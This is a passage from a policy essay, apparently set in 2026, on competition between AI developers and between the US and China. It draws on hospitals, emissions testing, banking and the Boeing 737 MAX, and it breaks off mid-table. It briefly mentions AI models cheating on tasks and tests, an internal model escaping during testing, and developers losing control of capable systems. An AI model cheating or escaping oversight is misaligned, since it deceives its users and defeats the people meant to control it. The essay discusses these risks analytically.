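Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause on its own. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most capable systems. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops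 Its Huge Safety Pledge* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company gave other reasons too. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one did less to persuade governments and rivals to act than Anthropic had hoped. Washington had turned against regulation. Some safeguards needed at later levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible without government help. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, note that the Pentagon was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract with Anthropic that week, but say it isn't clear whether the two events were connected.

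These reasons explain why the old commitment was hard to keep, but the argument about pausing alone is weaker than it looks. By the policy's own account, the situation it describes had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can also lower the danger considerably, though much less than a common rule would.

Anthropic replaced its old commitment with published goals, regular risk reports and some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it promises to delay until it matches them. These promises suit an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to be careful as long as the others are.

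But the promises don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. The leading American companies are close in capability, and the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade to one of the companies trying to catch up with them. This omission is also in tension with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul.

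Breaking a commitment can also make later agreements harder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that other developers and governments now have less reason to trust such promises from anyone. This could matter a great deal in an assurance game, where restraint depends on trust. thezvi also credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the commitment in practice.

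Some written commitments still mattered after the weakening. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026 under its own framework, even though the framework had included the clause about rivals for more than a year.

### The campaign against Anthropic's reputation

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. More than 1,000 people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, including some who want to stop AI development and some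 who want to speed it up.

The charge about branding directly challenges the idea of a race to the top. Rewards for safety can improve an industry only if outsiders can tell a careful company from one that merely seems careful. Otherwise, a company can collect the reward without being careful. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that calls for caution could help both companies with investors and in politics.

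The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but "quietly" is unfair, since the company published a long explanation the same day. As for racing, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. That is hard to reconcile with a warning about the same process, unless one accepts Amodei's argument that a careful company must stay at the frontier.

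The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei counts the company's role in California's safety law, SB 53, among its costly decisions for safety. Both could be true, since a company can support a law and still try to make it less strict.

Anthropic does better than some of its rivals in the critics' own evaluations. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after his institute ranked Anthropic first. In the Center for AI Safety's test, published in October, a Claude model cheated much less often than models from Google and SpaceXAI. These results don't contradict the statement, because a company can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough.

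Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. If the criticism prompted any of these steps, it would be an example of a company acting more safely to protect its reputation. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the company may have planned them before the statement.

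### Hospitals that competed for patients

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence that competition can save lives. From January 2006, National Health Service patients who needed planned treatment could choose between several hospitals, and the government paid the hospital a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals could not compete on price, so they had to attract patients with better care, shorter waits or something else patients wanted. Economists could then compare how death rates changed in areas where patients had many hospitals within reach and areas where they had few.

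In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues looked at deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures much by attracting healthier people. After the reform, the death rate fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper used a similar design and found that a 10 percent fall in market concentration lowered heart attack deaths by about 3 percent, without raising hospitals' spending.

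Critics doubt the explanation because heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. Supporters reply that a hospital competing for other patients may improve its management, which would help all its patients. The comparison over time rules out fixed differences between cities and the countryside, but not other changes that reached cities at the same time as the reform.

An earlier reform, in the 1990s, had the opposite effect. It let hospitals compete on price, with health authorities and some family doctors buying care on patients' behalf. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition reduced their waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish death rates for individual hospitals until 1999. Hospitals seem to have shortened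 waits at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

### Inspectors who competed for drivers

A study of vehicle inspections in New York State suggests that a fixed price isn't enough to make competition safe. The state required drivers to have their cars' emissions tested but let them choose between private garages, and it limited what the garages could charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, comparing garages that had many local competitors with those that had few and allowing for differences between the cars.

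Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The researchers could not assign competitors to garages at random, so unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods might contribute to the result. But competition is a simple explanation, because drivers want to pass and other people breathe most of the pollution. As in the English hospitals, competition gave customers more of what they wanted, which in this case was a less honest test.

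The same problem can arise if AI developers choose and pay the people who check their work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators desks at the company. He points out that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who depend on developers for money, or hope to work for them later, might become as compliant as Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

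An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this concern and suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

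### Banks with less to lose

Competition can also encourage firms to take risks by making their future less valuable. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why so many American banks failed in the 1980s. For decades, the law had protected banks from much competition, so a banking licence was valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition increased, licences lost value and banks had less to lose by taking risks. Government insurance protected most depositors, so they had little reason to avoid risky banks.

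Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 60 or going bankrupt. If its future profits are worth 100, it expects to gain 30 and lose 50, so it refuses. If competition reduces its future profits to 40, it expects to gain 30 and lose only 20, so it accepts. Depositors are no worse off either way, because the insurer pays for the losses.

Keeley tested this on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, using the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets as a sign of market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors considered them safer. But good management could raise a bank's market value and make it safer, even without market power. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*,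 also describe an opposing effect. Banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans, which can push borrowers into riskier projects.

By Keeley's argument, high expected profits could make AI companies more cautious. Anthropic's shares were worth more than a trillion dollars at the end of November 2026, so the company has much to lose from a ruinous disaster. But a large part of that value may depend on staying ahead of rivals. If a delay would destroy as much of the value as a disaster would, high expected profits give the company as much reason to hurry as to be careful.

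### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing hurried the 737 MAX because of competition from Airbus, and people died. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s.

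The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Airlines didn't want to pay to retrain their pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

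The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put pressure on the schedule and costs of Boeing's 737 MAX. It also blamed the regulator, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Airlines could see the plane's price, fuel bill and training costs, but not easily how its software might fail.

A single disaster can't show that competition makes flying more dangerous in general. Airbus faced the same competition, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the two companies competed. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such losses had not deterred its managers, perhaps because they did not believe the software was dangerous.

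### Where AI fits

In these cases, competition improved safety where buyers could see it and would be harmed without it, and eroded safety where the harm fell on others or stayed hidden. The cases are too few and too different to establish a general law, and Keeley's argument depends more on how much a firm has to lose. But visibility and who bears the harm still help to separate the AI hazards that the market might reduce from those it might make worse. The last column of the table is only an inference from the other industries.

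| Hazard | Can customers see it? | Who bears the harm? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent cheats on a customer's task | Often, after some use | Mostly the customer | Reduces the hazard |
| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | Rarely | The public | Weakens safeguards that also block harmless requests |
| An internal model escapes during testing | No | Other companies and the public | Rewards spending less on monitoring |
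| A developer loses control of a much more capable system | No, until it is too late | Everyone | Rewards speed |

AI therefore fits both descriptions, but its worst hazards are more like vehicle emissions than hospital care. A company that buys a chatbot for its customer service staff will notice wrong answers but not weak biological safeguards. If it notices strong safeguards, it will probably be because they blocked a legitimate question. The complaints that led Anthropic to loosen some of its filters in September, and its rivals' sales pitch about biology, fit this pattern.

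Competition for staff is a more promising way to raise safety standards than competition for customers, because the people who build AI systems can see much more than customers can. They know whether a test took place, and they would also suffer in a shared disaster. But their interests are mixed, since many own shares in their employer and gain if it wins. Employers could also satisfy them with safety practices they can see while still moving too fast for anybody to be safe.

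Independent tests, such as Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates, could make more hazards visible to customers, much as published death rates did for hospitals. But developers could concentrate on whatever the tests measure, as English hospitals did in the 1990s, when waiting times improved while heart attack care got worse. Better information also does little when the buyer isn't the person at risk. Drivers in New York would not have chosen stricter garages if somebody had published how lenient each one was.

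Liability could make developers pay for some of the harm they cause, though no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. For such hazards, a race to the top may achieve most when it leads to law, as when voluntary frameworks helped to shape SB 53. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards has a commercial reason to support laws that require its rivals to have them too. Karpf warns that such a company will favour the rules that it already follows and that burden its rivals most. The new laws also leave developers a lot of discretion. SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets the company decide how strict the framework is.

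## The case against calling US and Chinese AI development a race

Laws such as SB 53 bind American developers but do little to restrain their Chinese rivals, so opponents often argue that these laws would help China win. Critics reply that the two countries are not in a race, or that calling their rivalry a race makes it more dangerous. They have good evidence that China's government has not organised a rush to superintelligence, but less evidence that the two countries would behave differently if politicians stopped calling their rivalry a race.

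### What American officials fear

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's opening claims that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares this to the space race and calls for removing regulations that slow companies down. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some Democrats agree about the stakes. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

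Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won and that America's large defence budget would not protect it (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Amodei wants the industry to slow down but agrees with Bessent about this danger. In remarks quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he explains that he expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

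Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing from four assumptions: that somebody can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because in most technologies the leader is only slightly ahead. Its supporters usually appeal to self-improving AI.

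Suppose that AI capability doubles at regular intervals and China stays seven months behind the US, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If self-improving AI cuts the doubling time to one month, the same seven-month lag makes the leader 128 times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in power. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous moment, while a country in a close contest could not.

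### No finish line

The space race had an obvious end when one side put people on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no such endpoint. Each side will keep accumulating dangerous capabilities, and being ahead one year doesn't settle who will be ahead the next.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement changes this. Most technologies show diminishing returns, and software improvements still have to wait for chips, factories and electricity. If the leader's progress levels off, a follower seven months behind will reach the same level about seven months later. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by using those months to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

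Even a large lead in AI might not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where level 30 might give a country complete dominance over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which someone would still have to build. Arbel and Tokson add that China keeps many of its nuclear systems off computer networks, so an AI attack could not easily disarm it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence. He points out that America lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

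Defenders of the race view can answer that even a brief lead may do lasting damage, since a country might lose a war in much less than seven months. Bauschard, who is otherwise critical of the race view, concedes that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks and America could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them.

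But this reply is about a particular weapon and the defences against it, which is different from having the top-ranked model. America could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard therefore asks officials who warn of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how large the gap would be and how long it would last. The missing finish line is a good objection to the idea that one breakthrough will settle everything, but it doesn't show that leads are harmless. The two countries could still be racing in the looser sense, in which being early brings a large reward.

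### Followers learn from the leader

Arbel and Tokson argue that in AI, unlike in an ordinary race, the leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

Secrecy doesn't fully prevent this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Followers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.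 A government can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop the most determined state attackers.

Leaders in some technologies have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI partly depends on both too, because training the best models takes many advanced chips. A government that restricts chip sales and improves security at its AI companies could therefore preserve some of its lead. A country that relies on copying may also find it hard to overtake the country it copies.

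US officials use much the same evidence to argue the opposite. On the day Bessent gave his warning, the FBI and two other agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. The agencies see this as a threat to America's lead, but Arbel and Tokson see it as a reason to expect less from racing, since each American advance also helps China get something similar sooner.

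The diffusion argument also bears on Bessent's claim, reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, that America can't pause because China won't. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. It probably wouldn't stop them, because they now produce ideas that others want to copy. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Diffusion also complicates Amodei's plan to slow down by no more than America's lead allows, because that lead will usually be small if knowledge spreads quickly.

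### Losing control of the winning system

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the assumptions behind racing and argues that they make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, China would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the case for racing depends on China realising this. America might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be close and America could easily lose.

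If America avoided a war, it would still have to control the system it had built. By assumption, that system could overpower a nuclear-armed state, so it could also overpower its maker if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual rise, and that control is likely to be hardest during such a leap. Even a system that obeyed orders would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

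Rendall and colleagues' argument works best against people who are confident that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Someone who expects only a moderate advantage has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack or an all-powerful machine, but also less reason to race. The danger of war is the least certain part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that America risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

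Security scholars also disagree about whether slower AI development would make relations between states more stable. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could increase stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

Supporters of racing sometimes reply that safety research needs the most capable models, so slowing down would delay it as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overlooks how much of that research depends on developers being able to stop. A test showing that the next model will be unsafe is of little use if the developer won't hold the model back for fear of falling behind. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces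 it. And better models can't do much to speed up a treaty or a new law.

A more serious reply is that these dangers will exist anyway if China races, so America can only choose whether to compete or let China win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no country is ever in that situation, because a rival's choice depends partly on what it sees others doing. Their case against racing therefore depends on what China is doing now and how it responds to America.

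### How talk of a race could start one

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response, which can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. If America builds military AI because it fears China, China may see this as preparation for domination and build more of its own, which confirms America's fear.

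Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk can create this dilemma where none existed, because it shapes how the other side interprets each new investment. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They warned that these risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

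There are signs of such a reaction in China. NDTV Profit reports Bessent's remarks alongside those of Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who accused America of seeking dominance through AI. Gao said that China would never allow any country to achieve such dominance, and that this is why China is so committed to "AI leadership". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

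These are two people's remarks, and neither shows that the Chinese government changed its plans. American policy may also matter more than talk of a race. America began its broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022, and China would have had reason to build up its own industry even if no American official had mentioned a race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the role-play game Intelligence Rising in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That is one moderator's judgement, but an export ban would provoke China whether or not anyone called the competition a race.

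Some critics also give too one-sided an account of how the rivalry began. American politicians may have misread China's aim, but they didn't invent the rivalry. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged at the time that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including such announcements.

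### Who benefits from the story

American companies had reasons to encourage that misreading. Transformer, a publication about AI politics, bases much of its account on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and copyright. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

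People can profit from a true claim, so these motives don't refute it, but they are a reason to check what companies say about China against other evidence, particularly when the companies know more about AI than the officials they are lobbying. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI companies to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats.

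The frequency of the argument also suggests that lobbyists expect it to work. Sacks told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Arbel and Tokson think the framing undermines regulation, but they support this with quotations from politicians and lobbyists, not an experiment. Researchers could test it by describing the same safety law to two randomly chosen groups, mentioning a race with China to only one, and comparing their support for the law. Even a clear result among voters might not hold for officials, who hear the argument every week and have other sources of information.

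### What China seems to be aiming for

China's 2017 plan set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030, which American officials often quote. As Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out, that is a different goal from building superintelligence. Later Chinese documents are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it.

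Translation may make even this sound more dramatic than it is. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Advisers in China seem less convinced than many Americans that AGI is near. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, reports that most influential advisers regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. Some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

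Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent much less on it than their American rivals. Transformer estimates that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison is only a rough guide to the two countries, because it covers one developer from each and an efficient developer can do more with each dollar.

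The strongest evidence against a state-led race is that nobody has seen China gather its scarce chips into one large project, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would have a strong reason to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of an investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project in 2025, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power by May 2026. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also don't see the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They think America hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

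A government can keep a military project out of its public plans, which weakens all this evidence. China's priorities could also change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry. Ng also thinks it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on AGI, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. If those limits eased, or if American systems began to improve themselves very quickly, Beijing might decide that it wanted superintelligence. The evidence makes it unlikely that China's government has been in an all-out race so far, but it can't show what the government would do in 2028.

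### How far behind China is

American officials have described China's lag of roughly seven to nine months in different ways. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* (May 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China is "trailing substantially". By September he was warning that China could pull away. The Straits Times thought these remarks were aimed at Americans who oppose new data centres near their homes, and linked them to worries about downloadable Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper.

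Both descriptions could be accurate. An eight-month lag may not matter to a company choosing a cheap chatbot, but it might matter a great deal to a general planning cyber defences. Outsiders can measure only the models they can use, and American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems may therefore be larger than the gap between their public models, unless Chinese developers are also holding back stronger models.

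A lead of seven to nine months gives the United States some time for extra testing, so the claim that any delay would let China win is exaggerated. But a long pause by the United States alone could use up that lead, even if Chinese progress also slowed.

### If the rivalry is real anyway

The best reply to the critics is that the two countries are rivals however people describe them. If Chinese AI leads to better drones, for example, America will need better defences. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, limited only by money and physics. Many critics concede part of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call some competition between the countries inevitable for now, and Bauschard thinks it would be reckless for America to abandon AI and hope that others follow.

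Race language doesn't seem to dictate policy. Under President Biden, officials who wanted to beat China to AGI restricted China's supply of chips. Under President Trump, David Sacks has argued that winning means having the world run on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Officials have used the same goal to justify both withholding chips and selling them. This suggests that officials often choose a policy for other reasons and then present it as a way to win. If so, a different slogan might not have changed policy much.

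Arbel and Tokson go too far when they write that safety cooperation, slower development and international agreements are inconceivable as long as the only question is who finishes first. The Trump administration kept calling AI development a race in 2026 and still delayed some American models. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing about testing models and reporting serious incidents, though the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

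Bessent credits America's lead for China's willingness to talk, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He may be right, but Chinese officials were already calling for international cooperation on AI safety in 2025. America was ahead then too, so we can't tell from the timing whether Chinese officials wanted to talk because China was behind or because they were worried about the technology.

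The critics' case is stronger when it is about specific decisions. Suppose a law would require one extra month of safety testing and shorten America's lead from eight months to seven. An official who weighs the tradeoff would ask whether the testing is worth a month, but one who believes that the first to finish takes everything may see the lost month as an unacceptable risk and never ask what the tests could find. Arbel and Tokson point out that governments routinely accept some loss of competitiveness to make medicines, cars and power plants safer. They want officials to treat AI the same way, and the rivalry with China does not prevent that.

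Mistaken beliefs about China can also do harm. In the assurance game described at the start, with a lone racer's payoff at 2.5, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the true chance were 80 percent but officials were convinced that China was already racing, they would race when restraint was the better choice. They would also see little point in paying for inspections that could correct them. This is the most important reason to object to the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, but it holds only if that claim is false. If China did begin such a race, denying it would be just as dangerous.

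Finding a replacement for the race framing is harder. Arbel and Tokson propose "American AI leadership" based on systems that are more useful, reliable and safe. This rewards better things than speed, but leadership still means being ahead of somebody, so Kohn's complaint about ranking countries by their test scores would apply to it too. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finish line that brings a permanent advantage. Officials could avoid the problem by setting goals that don't depend on rank, such as a power grid that can survive AI-assisted attacks. Chinese progress might make that goal harder to reach, but America could still reach it if China were ahead in AI.

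## The argument that racing is inevitable, tested against history

Many people who dislike the AI race also think that nobody can avoid it. Their argument has four premises:

- The reward for building the most capable AI is very large.
- Several companies and states can pursue it.
- None of them can make the others hold back.
- A developer that holds back therefore only changes who wins.

If all four are true, even a developer that fears the technology has a reason to build it. The argument works better for states than for companies, because a government can restrict companies but nobody has that kind of authority over the United States and China.

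People also mean different things by "inevitable". Some mean that each developer does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. Others mean that somebody always builds a technology once it becomes possible, or that an agreement to slow down is politically out of reach. One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, two governments might both prefer restraint but fail to agree because neither trusts the other.

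### Who thinks the race is inevitable

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mostly argues that nobody can stop people from building AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he writes that AI is "math and code", which is much easier to come by than plutonium. Anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, so he thinks only a world government monitoring every computer could stop them. He then urges the West to win the race with China and to let companies build AI as fast as they can.

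But he doesn't want anyone to stop. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, because a machine has no goals, and he considers developing AI a moral obligation. The case for racing is easy to make if it carries so little danger. His point about free courses is also weaker than it looks. A student can build a small model at home, but that doesn't mean nobody could slow down the few projects that need enormous data centres.

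By contrast, when a friend asked the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". In an essay for The Free Press, he points out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he expects AI to survive the bankruptcy of a major developer in the same way. This is a good reason to think a financial crash wouldn't end AI development, but it is less relevant to laws and agreements. Cowen also grants that the exact speed of development will vary with economic and political circumstances, and that speed is what people who want pacing are asking to change.

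In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful" and argues that it wouldn't last. He reasons that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that being a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do so. He cites the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

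Aschenbrenner claims that rivals can't reach an agreement while the race is close. He wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once it is clear that they will win.

Others have more ordinary political reasons to doubt that a slowdown will happen. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, considers a slowdown possible in theory but calls the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Pethokoukis's reasons for doubt in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) include political polarisation, competition with China, the benefits people expect from AI and the failures of social media regulation. But these are forecasts about politicians, who can change their minds quickly. Pethokoukis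 had just written that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. One side can at least hope to win an arms race, she argues, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could be the losing move. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more safely than Bob, who might sprint too.

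Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the same point with three simple games. In each, building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 10. If only one player builds and there is no disaster, that player takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
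|---|---|---|---|---|
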